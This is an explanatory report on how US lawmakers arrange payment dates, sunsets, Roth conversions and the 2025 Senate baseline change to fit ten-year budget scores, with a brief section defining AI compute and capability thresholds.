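# Gaming fixed evaluation horizons in budget scoring, and what AI risk assessment can learn from it

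## How budget scoring works and what it means to game it

Budget scoring means estimating, before a legislature votes on a bill, how the bill would change government spending, revenue and the deficit over a fixed number of future years. Members of the US Congress call the estimate a score and the period, now usually ten years, the budget window. Under congressional rules, a bill whose score doesn't meet the requirements can lose a provision, or need 60 votes in the Senate instead of a simple majority. Over several decades, the people who write bills have learned to arrange payment dates, start dates and expiry clauses so that the score meets the requirements. Critics call this gaming, or gimmickry. Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to rely on fixed measures too, such as the amount of computation that went into a model. The budget record may hold lessons for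 them, depending on how closely the two settings match.

The 2017 tax law, known as the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, is a convenient bill to follow because it went through every stage of the budget process. It cut the corporate tax rate permanently and individual income tax rates temporarily.

### From draft to score

Budget scoring starts with a baseline, the projection against which Congress measures a bill's effect. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that Congress created in 1974, publishes this baseline regularly. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), it covers ten years and assumes that current laws on spending and revenue will generally stay in place. It is a benchmark, not a prediction. For most taxes, CBO applies the assumption almost literally, so if a statute ends a tax cut in year eight, projected revenue rises in year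 eight. Budget experts call this a current-law baseline. A current-policy baseline instead assumes that expiring provisions continue, so extending them appears to cost nothing.

Congress requires CBO's baseline to treat certain expiring provisions as permanent, as Hadley (2018) explained in *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*, testimony he gave as CBO's deputy director. These provisions include the federal gasoline tax and many spending programs, such as food assistance, with outlays above $50 million in the current year. According to Hadley, the rule tends to make deficit projections more accurate because Congress often extends such programs. He noted that it also makes some extensions look free, and makes a program that its sponsors plan to end look more expensive than they intend.

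In October 2017 the House and Senate adopted a budget resolution, an agreement on budget totals that does not itself become law. It included instructions for reconciliation, a procedure that limits Senate debate on a bill to 20 hours. Opponents of an ordinary bill can prolong debate until 60 senators vote to end it, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority because its debate is limited. *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's own research staff, counts 29 such bills since 1980, of which 24 became law. Each instruction gives a committee a dollar amount to meet over a period of years but cannot dictate policy, so the committee has wide freedom in how to meet it.

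Committee staff then write the text. As they do, CBO gives them preliminary estimates by phone, by email and in meetings, and keeps those estimates confidential as long as the proposal is private. Hadley noted that members sometimes modify their proposals in response. *Broken Budgeting*, a 2025 law review article by Sarin, draws on a survey of congressional drafters by the legal scholars Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck. One drafter told them that in tax and spending programs "you live and die by the score"; another described starting from a number and working back to "retrofit the policy to the score". Adjusting a proposal to its score is not improper, since a budget limit is supposed to change what drafters write. But preliminary estimates also let drafters see how a design scores before they commit to it, and try again if they dislike the result.

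The formal score comes from CBO or, for most tax provisions, from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), whose figures CBO must use by law. These two bodies are the scorekeepers. If D is the deficit in a given year with the bill in force, and B is the deficit for that year in the baseline, the ten-year score is a plain sum:

Score = (D₁ − B₁) + (D₂ − B₂) + … + (D₁₀ − B₁₀)

The score counts costs in full through year ten and excludes everything after that. The total also doesn't show whether costs are rising or falling. A program that costs $10 billion every year scores at $100 billion, and so does one that costs nothing for nine years and $100 billion a year from then on. JCT estimated that the 2017 law would reduce revenue by about $1.5 trillion over the ten years.

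Auerbach (2004), in *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control*, points out that a very long budget window includes years for which today's legislation is essentially meaningless. A short window can make it easier to move costs outside it. The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 tested new policies over a five-year window. Sarin cites a 1993 warning to a House subcommittee by Robert Reischauer, then CBO's director, that sponsors would find it easier to push their costs past the end of the period as 1995 approached.

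Scorekeepers estimate the effects of a bill as written. If the text ends a tax cut in year eight, the score ends it in year eight, even when every sponsor has promised to renew it. CBO says in an undated explanation of its methods that there is "no plausible alternative to that approach", because an estimate that included the agency's own guesses about future votes would be hard to interpret and less useful to Congress. The agency does predict how farmers, patients and taxpayers will respond to a law, but not what Congress will do later. Another reason, which CBO does not give, seems at least as strong. If analysts discounted promises they found implausible, two bills with identical wording could receive different scores depending on who sponsored them, and a nonpartisan office that rated politicians' sincerity would not last long. But the convention also lets a drafter write in an end date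 that nobody believes, and the scorekeeper has to calculate as if it were true.

### From score to vote

CBO's estimates are advisory, and the House and Senate Budget Committees handle enforcement. CRS's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that the Senate's presiding officer relies on the chair of the Budget Committee to determine a reconciliation bill's budgetary effects. Chairs have normally adopted the numbers from CBO and JCT. *Playing By the (Budget) Rules* (2018), by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, warned that everyone expects the chair to use the official scorekeepers but the law doesn't require it. In 2025 the Senate chair used that discretion to replace the baseline.

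Congress enforces budget rules through points of order, which are formal objections that a bill, or some part of it, breaks a rule. The rules don't apply automatically, so a member has to object while the measure is pending. The Senate can waive many budget rules, but that often takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60 votes. A provision that draws a valid objection therefore often needs the supermajority that reconciliation was meant to avoid.

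The Byrd rule is the most important basis for objecting to provisions in reconciliation bills. It is named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who complained in 1985 that a pending bill held 122 items that didn't belong in it. According to CRS's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2016), the Senate adopted his amendment by 96 votes to 0 on October 24, 1985, it took effect as law in April 1986, and Congress made it permanent in 1990. Under the rule's six tests, a provision is "extraneous" if, for example, it has no budgetary effect, its budgetary effect is merely incidental to some other purpose, or it changes Social Security. A successful objection removes only the offending words from the bill. From late 1985 to 2016, the Senate disposed of 70 objections, formally called points of order, under the rule. The chair sustained 60 of them at least in part, and senators rejected 48 of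 57 motions to waive the rule.

One of the six tests concerns the budget window directly. Budget Counsel's *The Byrd Rule on Extraneous Matter in Reconciliation* (1990), an annotated text of the law, traces it to an amendment of September 1987. Under this test, a provision is out of order if it raises spending or cuts revenue in any year after the window, unless other provisions in the same title of the bill (in practice, the same committee's section) offset the cost in that year. Scorekeepers do not usually publish dollar figures for those later years, though CBO may state whether a title would increase deficits in them, so the Senate often knows only the direction of a bill's effect after the window. In the 2017 law, by CRS's account, drafters responded to the rule by pairing the corporate rate cut with enough offsets to make it permanent and giving the individual cuts, which lacked them,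 an expiry date.

Sometimes a provision's survival depends on the score itself. In 1996 the budget resolution required the Senate Finance Committee to cut outlays by $36.578 billion in fiscal year 2002, among other targets. CBO's score showed that the committee's title in that year's welfare bill fell short of the 2002 target. Under another of the Byrd rule's tests, that shortfall made any provision in the title extraneous if it raised spending or cut revenue. Senator Trent Lott used this test to strike some added Medicaid spending.

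The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises the presiding officer on questions of interpretation. Most of this work happens in advance, in a review of the draft that Senate staff call the "Byrd bath", so drafters can rewrite provisions that would fail. Wording can decide the outcome, as it did for a 2015 health bill. The House version repealed the individual mandate, the legal requirement that most Americans hold health insurance. The parliamentarian advised that repeal was extraneous because the savings, about $147 billion over ten years when combined with those from repealing the employer mandate, were merely incidental to a huge change in social policy. Senate drafters then kept the mandate but set the penalty for ignoring it at zero dollars. The parliamentarian accepted that version, reasoning that penalties are inherently budgetary, although some people argued that the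 two texts amounted to the same policy. CRFB's *Reconciliation 101* (2026) records that the 2017 tax law used the same workaround.

Reconciliation bills also face pay-as-you-go rules, or PAYGO, under which new tax cuts or mandatory spending (spending that continues automatically under existing law, such as Medicare) must be offset. The Senate has its own PAYGO rule, which a budget resolution can set aside. There is also a statutory version, which dates from 2010. CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) explains how it works. The White House budget office keeps two running scorecards, one over five years and one over ten, and records the average annual effect of each session's new laws on both. Laws that add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten add $2 billion a year to the five-year scorecard and $4 billion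 a year to the ten-year one. If either scorecard shows a debit for the coming budget year when the session ends, the president must order across-the-board cuts within 14 days.

No president has ever had to order the automatic spending cuts required by the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. Between 2010 and 2025, Congress kept about $17 trillion in costs off the act's ten-year scorecard or erased them later. Nearly $1.5 trillion of that came from the 2017 tax law. The Byrd rule kept drafters from putting the exemption in the tax bill, so Congress put it in a stopgap spending bill that was subject to the Senate's 60-vote threshold and became law on the same day. The tax bill, without the exemption, needed only a simple majority.

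### What counts as gaming

From here on, "gaming" means lawfully choosing a design feature because it improves the measured result, even though it does not improve what the result is supposed to measure.

The word "lawfully" excludes fraud. A drafter who games a score tells the scorekeeper nothing false. Every date and dollar amount is in the bill for anyone to read, and CRFB calls budget gimmicks "legal workarounds". *A Better Byrd Rule* (VerBruggen, 2025) describes even the 2025 replacement of the baseline, which broke with standard practice, as "violating no written rule".

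The phrase "choosing a design feature" excludes forecasting error, which the scorekeeper makes. CBO's estimate that universal preschool would cost $109 billion over a decade depended on how many states would join and how many parents would enroll their children, so it could have been badly wrong even if nobody had shaped the bill to distort it. CBO (2025) lists six common sources of uncertainty in its estimates, including vague legislative language, thin data and behavioral responses. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its errors should fall on both sides, whereas gaming moves the score toward whatever total the drafter needs. The phrase also excludes open overrides. When Congress exempts a law from the PAYGO scorecards, it defeats the rule without changing the law's design or its score.

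The last clause of the definition excludes honest adaptation. Suppose a committee may spend $150 billion over ten years and has drafted a benefit that costs $20 billion a year, so it cuts the benefit to $15 billion a year. The committee made the cut purely for the score, but the cut serves the purpose of the limit because the government will spend less both during the ten years and after them.

Motives are hard to observe, so a practical test for gaming is whether the designer would have chosen the feature if the measure had covered more years or its threshold had been different. A "no" is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove gaming. The committee in the last example would not have cut its benefit under a looser limit, but it wasn't gaming the score. The test finds features that exist because of the measure, so we also have to check whether the outcome the measure is meant to track improved.

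Changing a payment date is a clear case of gaming. Suppose a program pays hospitals on September 30 of year ten, and a drafter moves the payment to October 1, the first day of fiscal year eleven. The score falls by the full amount of the payment, though the hospitals get the same money a day later and the Treasury owes as much as before. With an eleven-year window, the change would gain nothing and nobody would make it. The motive is nearly as clear for the insurance mandate, because the record shows what legislators would have done without the constraint. The House had passed outright repeal, and the zero penalty appeared only after the parliamentarian said what the rules allowed. People disagreed about whether the rewrite also left the substance unchanged.

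Gaming is harder to identify in phase-ins. Suppose a new benefit will cost $20 billion a year once it is running. The agency in charge says it needs two years to write regulations and build an enrollment system, so the earliest sensible start is year three. That leaves eight years of spending in the ten-year window, for a score of $160 billion. The committee's limit is $120 billion, and the resulting bill starts the benefit in year five, which brings the score to exactly $120 billion. Its sponsors cite administrative readiness, but that explains only two of the four years of delay.

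In this case, the test has to address the length of the delay. The wait until year three doesn't depend on the window, but the further wait until year five probably does. Under a 20-year window with a limit twice as large, the committee would have had to delay the benefit until year nine to fit, and it would more likely have trimmed the benefit instead. Unlike the moved hospital payment, the extra delay produces a real saving, the $40 billion that the government would otherwise have spent in years three and four. But the government is still committed to spending $20 billion a year from then on, which the ten-year total makes look like an average of $12 billion. The committee complied honestly if the limit exists to restrain borrowing within the decade, but the last two years of delay are gaming if it exists to restrain the lasting cost of new laws. CRFB lists phase-ins among its 20 types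 of gimmick only when they are "arbitrary", and showing that requires evidence, such as the agency's own estimate of its lead time or a comparison of successive drafts with their preliminary scores. CBO keeps the preliminary scores of private drafts confidential, so many phase-ins will remain undecided. Any count of budget gaming will be too high if it includes them all and too low if it includes only those with proof of motive.

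Social scientists have two general statements of the problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the first, Goodhart's law, in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it as a means of control. A later paraphrase, now the popular version, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed the second, Campbell's law, in the same decade. It holds that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

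Rules for AI use a different kind of measure. Developers train a large AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on a vast body of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and for the largest models the count has 26 digits or more. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so developers and outside testers also run capability tests, in which they give the model tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or answering questions that would help someone build a biological weapon, and record how far it gets. A capability threshold is a level of such ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Many developers set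 their own thresholds in a safety framework, a published document that lists the risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches each level.

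## Moving payments across the edge of the budget window

The example of a hospital payment moved from September 30 to October 1, and so into the next fiscal year, was invented, but Congress has passed similar laws. Such timing shifts change when money reaches or leaves the Treasury but not the underlying obligation. They affect a score only if the money crosses an edge of the budget window. Moving a receipt from year five to year four changes only the figures for those two years.

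### The 2015 budget deal

In the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015, Congress raised its limits on annual appropriations by $80 billion over two years and looked for savings to offset the cost. Some came from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal agency that insures private pensions and charges employers a yearly premium. The premium is normally due on the fifteenth day of the tenth full month of the plan year, which is October 15 for a plan that follows the calendar year (Restuccia 2018, *Counsel Report on the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015*). For plan years starting in 2025, Congress moved the due date up a month, to September 15 for calendar-year plans. This shifted the premiums from fiscal year 2026 to fiscal year 2025, the last year of the budget window that began in fiscal 2016. CRFB puts the savings at $2.6 billion.

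The change applied only to that year. An employer on the calendar year would pay its 2024 premium in October 2024 and its 2025 premium in September 2025, both in fiscal 2025. It would then owe nothing in fiscal 2026 and go back to one payment in fiscal 2027. The Treasury gained only the use of $2.6 billion for a month, worth about $9 million at 4 percent interest, but the bill's score counted the full $2.6 billion.

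The shift shows up in CBO's *Estimate of Budgetary Effects of the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015* (2015), a table issued the day before the House voted. Spending savings in the pension title jump from $425 million in 2024 to $3,285 million in 2025. The table can't confirm the $2.6 billion exactly, because it predates a last amendment and does not separate the premium date from the title's other provisions. It does show that scorekeepers book these premiums as lower spending, not as higher revenue. That may have helped the drafters, because the PAYGO law excludes delayed spending and accelerated revenue around the tenth year but, as CRFB points out, does not exclude spending cuts pulled forward into that year.

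Congress did something similar with Medicare, the federal health program for older people. Since 2013, automatic cuts have reduced most Medicare payments to hospitals and doctors by 2 percent. The 2015 act extended these cuts to fiscal 2025. According to CRFB, the added year of cuts would normally have run from February 2025 to January 2026, with the last four months outside the window. Congress instead set the cut at 4 percent for the first six months and zero for the other six. A hospital with steady billing would lose the same amount over the year, but all of the savings would fall inside the window. This added about $5 billion to the savings in fiscal 2025.

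The device was already two years old. At the end of 2013 Congress extended the cuts through 2023, and about $2.1 billion of the savings spilled over into fiscal 2024. *Budget Gimmicks Increase Federal Spending and Mask True Costs of Legislation* (Bogie, 2017), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how Congress pulled that money back into 2023 to help pay for a three-month delay of a cut in doctors' fees. Restuccia gives the resulting rates as 2.9 percent in the first half of the year and 1.11 percent in the second. A 2014 law extended the cuts through 2024, with a rate of 4 percent in the first half of that year and zero in the second. The 2015 act then restored a flat 2 percent in both years and moved the 4-and-zero split to the new final year, 2025. CBO's table shows the act's budget enforcement title raising spending by $5.8 billion across 2023 and 2024, then cutting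 it by $19.8 billion in 2025, so Congress was in effect using savings from the new final year to cover the cost of undoing the earlier shifts.

Most of the 2025 figure was a real saving, because Medicare would pay less in the added year than it otherwise would have, and only the bunching was a timing shift. According to CRS's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026), Congress has extended the automatic cuts ten times since 2013, often to offset other costs, and the Medicare cuts now run into the first part of fiscal 2033.

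### Corporate tax payments

Corporations pay estimated income tax in four instalments, due on April 15, June 15, September 15 and December 15 (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024). The September instalment is due two weeks before the fiscal year ends. Congress can move billions of dollars between two fiscal years by changing the date or size of that instalment, without changing the total tax corporations owe.

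A tax law of May 2003 let corporations move part of a tax payment into the next fiscal year. The IRS's *New Law Allows Postponement of Portion of September 2003 Estimated Tax Installment* (2003) explained that they could postpone 25 percent of the payment due on September 15, 2003 until October 1, the first day of fiscal 2004. Both dates fell inside the law's budget window, so the ten-year score did not change. Such a shift can help only in meeting a limit on a single year's figures, though the IRS notice gives no motive for it.

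In an earlier case, Congress shifted tax payments to satisfy a budget rule, according to Withers's *New estimated tax payment rules*. On November 27, 1991, Congress renewed several expiring tax breaks for six months, at a cost of $3.2 billion over five years. PAYGO rules required an offset, which Congress found by making certain corporations pay their estimated tax sooner. Faster payment raises extra revenue only once, in the year when the Treasury collects that year's tax and part of the next year's, so Congress would need another offset when the tax breaks came up for renewal again. The 2001 tax cut also shifted corporate payments, and CRFB had to remove those shifts from its figures to chart the law's underlying cost.

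Congress can also change when it collects tax without changing a due date. In 2012, 2014 and 2015 it allowed employers to put less money into their pension plans for some years, a provision known as pension smoothing. Contributions are tax-deductible, so employers who contribute less pay more tax at first, then less when they have to catch up. The 2014 version was scored as saving $6.4 billion. CRFB breaks this into a gain of $19 billion in the first seven years and a loss of almost $13 billion in the next four, and it puts the likely loss after that at $7 billion or more.

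### Roth retirement accounts

Retirement accounts allow a subtler shift because the taxpayer chooses when to pay. In a traditional individual retirement account, savers deduct contributions and pay tax when they withdraw the money. In a Roth account, which Congress introduced in 1997, they contribute after-tax money and owe nothing at withdrawal. A saver can convert a traditional account into a Roth account by paying the tax immediately. Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, notes that the two kinds of account are equivalent when tax rates stay constant, although the government receives the money at different times.

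Suppose a saver has $10,000 in a traditional account and a tax rate of 20 percent. If she converts today, the government collects $2,000 and the remaining $8,000 stays in the Roth account. If she leaves the money alone and it earns 5 percent a year for 20 years, the result is:

Balance in year 20 = $10,000 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ $26,533

Tax in year 20 = 20% × $26,533 ≈ $5,307

Present value of that tax = $5,307 ÷ 1.05²⁰ ≈ $2,000

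The present value of a later amount is the sum that would grow into it if invested today. By that measure, the conversion leaves the government no better or worse off. The saver also ends up with about $21,226 either way. But the ten-year score counts the $2,000 and not the $5,307, so it shows a gain.

The result depends on discounting the future tax at the rate the account earns. Discounted at 3 percent, which is closer to what a government might pay to borrow, the $5,307 would be worth about $2,938 today, and even a plain conversion would look like a loss. But the account earns 5 percent only if its investments do well, so the future tax is also risky, and discounting it at a safe rate overstates its value.

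Because conversions are voluntary, what would otherwise be an even trade tends to become a loss for the Treasury. Savers have a reason to convert when they expect it to lower their taxes, and Congress can give them more reasons. The table shows the effects of three such reasons on the same $10,000 account, assuming that returns on ordinary savings are taxed at 20 percent each year.

| Terms of the conversion | Effect on ten-year revenue | Effect on present value |
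|---|---|---|
| Saver pays $2,000 at once, out of the account | +$2,000 | $0 |
| Saver pays in four yearly instalments of $500, starting now | +$2,000 | −$138 |
| Saver pays $2,000 at once, out of ordinary savings | about +$1,760 | −$348 |
| Saver's tax rate would have been 25 percent at withdrawal | +$2,000 | −$500 |

Instalments amount to an interest-free loan from the government. A saver who pays the tax out of ordinary savings keeps the full $10,000 in the Roth account, where its returns are not taxed. A saver who expects a higher tax rate in retirement locks in today's lower rate. The score still shows a gain in each of these cases.

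The 1997 law included tax incentives to switch from traditional to Roth accounts. Auerbach reports that the official estimate therefore showed higher revenue over the budget window, even though the change permanently reduced revenue in present value. He adds that revenue is also lost because the contribution limits are not adjusted for tax, so a saver who contributes the maximum shelters more in a Roth account than in a traditional one.

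Congress returned to the idea in 2006, when it removed a rule that barred people with incomes above $100,000 from converting. The figures here come from *Four Timing Gimmicks That Could Disguise Fiscally Irresponsible Individual Tax Reform*, published by the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. JCT estimated that the provision would raise $6.4 billion in its first decade. The Tax Policy Center projected that it would lose more than $12 billion in the second decade and another $30 billion in the third, and that it would lose money in present value over 40 years. The early revenue helped Congress extend tax cuts on dividends and capital gains, and kept the bill's ten-year cost low enough to avoid a Senate rule that would have required 60 votes. In January 2013 Congress eased conversions from workplace retirement plans, which raised about $12 billion in the early years and covered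 half the cost of scaling back that year's automatic spending cuts.

It is harder to tell whether this counts as gaming than it was for the premium date. Auerbach uses the Roth example to argue that it is difficult, if not impossible, to specify which budget changes are real. A legislator might favor Roth accounts under any budget window, because some savers prefer to pay their tax early. Using the 2006 provision as an offset is harder to defend. The same estimates add up to a loss of about $36 billion over 30 years, so under a 30-year window the provision would itself have needed an offset.

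### France Télécom and the euro

European governments had a similar opportunity in 1997. The Maastricht Treaty set 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) as the reference value for the maximum government deficit of countries that wanted to adopt the euro. The decision on the first members relied on figures for 1997. As with the one-year deficit targets that Congress set in the 1980s, money that arrived before the year ended counted in full.

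France was then preparing to sell shares in France Télécom, the state telephone operator. Most of its employees were civil servants, and the operator paid for their state pensions. The government agreed to take over the pension liabilities, and in return France Télécom paid it 37.5 billion francs in 1997, about €5.7 billion. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted the payment, a little under 0.5 percent of GDP, as revenue that reduced the deficit. France reported a deficit of 3.0 percent of GDP for the year, which would have been about 3.5 percent without the payment.

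The state took on a new obligation along with the cash, to pay the pensions over several decades, so this was more than a change of date. The deficit figure for 1997 included none of that cost. Later European accounting rules no longer let a government book such a lump sum as revenue when it arrives. The payment spared France from having to rely on a treaty clause that left room for a country whose deficit was falling and already close to 3 percent. France might have been admitted under that clause without the payment.

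### Are small, visible shifts harmless?

A reasonable defense of the plainest timing shifts is that they involve little money, are easy to find in the bill's text, and soon reverse themselves. CRFB's *Budget Deal Truly Offsets Only Half Its Cost* put the full cost of the 2015 deal at $154 billion, including interest. The premium shift, which it rounded to $3 billion, was about 2 percent of that, and employers lost a month's interest on one premium. A critic of the deal could fairly say that the premium date mattered much less than the $31 billion of extra war spending, which had no offset.

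The defense is right about the shift itself but leaves out the spending it was used to offset. Suppose Congress spends $2.6 billion in 2016 and cites the premium shift as the offset. By the end of fiscal 2026, the gain in premium revenue has reversed, while the $2.6 billion is still part of the federal debt and has been accumulating interest for ten years. The debt is almost exactly what it would have been with no offset. Bogie also cites a CBO finding that pension smoothing would leave pension plans more underfunded.

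The 2015 shifts also passed despite being visible. In a summary of the pending bill, which Restuccia reprints, the House Budget Committee wrote that the "policy justification for this change is unclear" about the premium date, and that it might be a gimmick. The House waived all points of order against considering the agreement, so no member could use one to stop the House from taking it up. It passed 266 to 167 on October 28, a day after CBO's first table appeared. Even specialists can miss part of a shift. CRFB's tally at the time listed the whole extension of the automatic cuts as a legitimate offset, and only its 2018 paper singled out the $5 billion of Medicare savings that had moved across the edge.

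A payment's size is also a poor guide to its importance when a rule has a sharp limit. The French payment was small relative to the French economy, but it was as large as the gap between a 3.5 percent deficit and the 3 percent reference value. A shift of $2.6 billion is trivial in a federal budget of trillions, but it could determine whether a bill that is $2 billion short meets its target.

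## Temporary laws meant to last, and the fight over the baseline

Moving a payment date usually changes a bill's score by a few billion dollars. A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. Adding one can change the score by hundreds of billions, because the score leaves out any cost after that date, even if the bill's sponsors plan to renew the provision. Congress wrote most of the individual tax cuts of 2001, 2003 and 2017 this way. In 2025, with the 2017 cuts about to expire, the Senate changed its baseline so that making them permanent appeared to cost nothing.

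### Why drafters add end dates

A limit on total cost gives drafters one reason to add a sunset. Suppose a budget resolution lets a committee cut taxes by $350 billion over ten years. The committee can write a tax cut worth $35 billion a year that lasts the whole decade, or one worth $70 billion a year that expires after five years:

$35 billion × 10 years = $350 billion

$70 billion × 5 years = $350 billion

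The two versions have the same score. But if a later Congress renews the $70 billion-a-year cut for the other five years, it will cost $700 billion over the decade, twice the limit. Renewing the cut may be easier than passing it was, because letting it expire would visibly raise taxes on people used to the lower rate.

The Byrd rule gives lawmakers a separate reason to make tax cuts temporary, but only in reconciliation bills. It tests whether a bill increases deficits after the budget window, so a tax cut without lasting offsets has to end by about the time the window closes, even if the bill costs far less than its limit. Roll Call's *'Current policy' debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* traces this use of sunsets to the mid-1990s, when lawmakers were considering reconciliation bills that would increase deficits. The parliamentarian advised that such bills were allowed as long as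 the costs did not continue past the window.

CRS gives two more examples of the rule's effects. In 2007 a Democratic Congress provided mandatory funding for Pell grants, which help low-income students pay for college, only for fiscal years 2008 to 2017. In 2003 Senator Jeff Sessions proposed a sunset for the tax increases that were helping to pay for that year's tax cuts. His amendment would have ended them in fiscal 2015, two years after the window closed, so the bill would have added to deficits from then on. A point of order defeated the amendment.

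The end date is often a clue to why the drafters made a law temporary. The Byrd rule can explain a sunset at the close of the budget window, but not one that comes years earlier.

### The tax cuts of 2001, 2003 and 2017

President George W. Bush's 2001 tax law cut income tax rates, raised the child tax credit and phased out the estate tax. The budget resolution allowed about $1.35 trillion of tax cuts through fiscal 2011. The Senate's version ended them on September 30, 2011, the last day of the window, which satisfied the Byrd rule. House and Senate negotiators then moved the date to December 31, 2010. That removed nine months of cost and helped the bill fit its limit, as did the slow phase-in of many cuts. As a result, the estate tax would disappear for people who died in 2010 and return in full for those who died in 2011.

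In 2003 a few Republican senators refused to support more than $350 billion in tax cuts, which set the limit. The new law brought forward some of the 2001 cuts and lowered tax rates on dividends and capital gains. Several of its provisions were set to expire after 2004, and the lower rates after 2008. The window ran through fiscal 2013, so the Byrd rule did not require such early expiration dates. House Speaker Dennis Hastert said at the time that the law could cost a trillion dollars because Congress could extend its provisions.

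Congress did extend most of them several times, until nearly all the 2001 and 2003 cuts were due to expire together at the end of 2012. According to Roll Call, the parties by then basically agreed on renewing cuts that made up about four-fifths of the cost. Republicans wanted to renew all the cuts, while Democrats wanted to exclude the best-off households. On January 1, 2013, hours after the cuts had expired, Congress passed a law that made them permanent for individuals with incomes up to $400,000 and couples up to $450,000. Above those levels, it let the top income tax rate rise. This was an ordinary bill with support from both parties, so the Byrd rule did not apply and Congress could make the cuts permanent without offsetting them.

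The official score showed the 2013 law adding about $4 trillion to deficits, measured against current law. The White House advertised the same law as reducing deficits by more than $600 billion, because it used a baseline in which all the tax cuts continued. Both figures were correct against their own baselines. President Barack Obama's budgets had used such a baseline since 2009, and the Bush administration had used one before that.

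The 2017 tax law used sunsets again, ending most of its individual tax cuts on December 31, 2025. The budget window ran to September 2027, so the Byrd rule would have let those cuts last about 21 months longer. The earlier date probably had more to do with the budget resolution's $1.5 trillion limit, since JCT's score came in just below it. Mick Mulvaney, then the White House budget director, said on television that November that making provisions expire was one way to "game the system".

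People on different sides of the later dispute agree that the drafters wanted the 2017 individual tax cuts to be permanent. House Budget Committee Democrats' *Current Policy Baseline Explainer* argues that Republicans set the cuts to expire because they could not make them permanent under the Byrd rule. Brookings' *How low can you go?*, which opposed changing the baseline, says that Republicans "surely intended" them to be permanent. The sunset therefore meets this report's definition of gaming about as clearly as a moved payment date does. The drafters would have chosen a later expiration date if the limit had been higher, and probably no date at all without the Byrd rule.

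### Build Back Better

Democrats used the same method on a large scale in 2021. Their Build Back Better bill began as a plan to spend about $3.5 trillion, which was more than some Democratic senators would accept. To bring the total down, its drafters kept many of the programs but shortened them. The version the House passed in November 2021 extended a larger child tax credit for one year, larger health insurance subsidies through 2025, and new child care and preschool programs for six years. Many of the tax increases that paid for these programs were permanent.

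CBO estimated that the bill would add $367 billion to deficits over ten years, or about $160 billion after counting the revenue expected from stricter tax enforcement. Two Republicans, Senator Lindsey Graham and Representative Jason Smith, then asked what the bill would cost if its main temporary programs were permanent. In December 2021 CBO answered that this version would add about $3 trillion to deficits. The White House replied that this version was not the bill before Congress, and that President Joe Biden would insist on paying for any extension.

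The reply had some merit, since a later Congress might have found offsets or let the programs end. But the $3 trillion estimate was for the plan that many sponsors hoped to see in force, and it weakened their case. Nine days later, Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote Democrats needed, announced that he would oppose the bill and complained that its supporters were hiding its real cost. The larger child tax credit, already in force, lapsed at the end of 2021.

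### The Senate's baseline in 2025

Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and wanted to make the 2017 tax cuts permanent through reconciliation. Measured against current law, that would cost nearly $4 trillion over ten years and continue to increase deficits afterward. Under the Byrd rule, they had to find lasting offsets or write another sunset, as in 2017.

The budget resolution adopted that April created a third option by setting limits for the two chambers' tax committees against different baselines. The House committee could increase deficits by up to $4.5 trillion relative to current law, and the Senate Finance Committee could increase them by $1.5 trillion relative to a baseline in which the expiring 2017 provisions continued. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Parliamentarians Advise, Senators Decide* (2025) called the use of a current-policy baseline for the resolution's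 totals a departure from past practice.

Graham, by then chair of the Senate Budget Committee, set the new baseline. He relied on section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, under which the Budget Committee estimates budgetary effects when the Senate enforces its rules. He also relied on the resolution, which let him adjust the baseline for current tax policy. JCT calculated the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law, and the scorekeepers added those extensions to the Senate's baseline. In June, JCT first measured the Senate's tax provisions this way and found they would cost about $442 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Senate GOP Slashes Official Cost of Megabill With Accounting 'Gimmick'* (2025).

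CBO still had to construct its own baseline as the law requires, so it prepared two estimates, as *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025) explains. The table compares the results. The current-law figures come from CBO's *Cost Estimate* (2025) of July 21, which covers the law as enacted. In the last column, the ten-year total for the same law under the Senate's baseline comes from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025). The other figures in that column come from CBO's *Cost Estimate* (2025) of June 28, which covers a Senate draft that changed before passage, so only the first row compares identical texts.

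| Effect on deficits | Current-law baseline | Senate's current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bill, 2025–2034 | +$3,394 billion | −$366 billion |
| Finance Committee title, 2025–2034 | +$3,580 billion | −$295 billion (June draft) |
| Whole bill, 2034 only | +$268 billion | −$224 billion (June draft) |
| Years after 2034 | Increase | No increase (June draft) |

The two totals for the enacted law differ by $3,760 billion, which Driessen (2025), in *Senate OBBBA Deficit Denial Was Decades in the Making*, gives as $3.8 trillion. The gap comes entirely from the choice of baseline, which doesn't change what taxpayers owe or how much the Treasury borrows.

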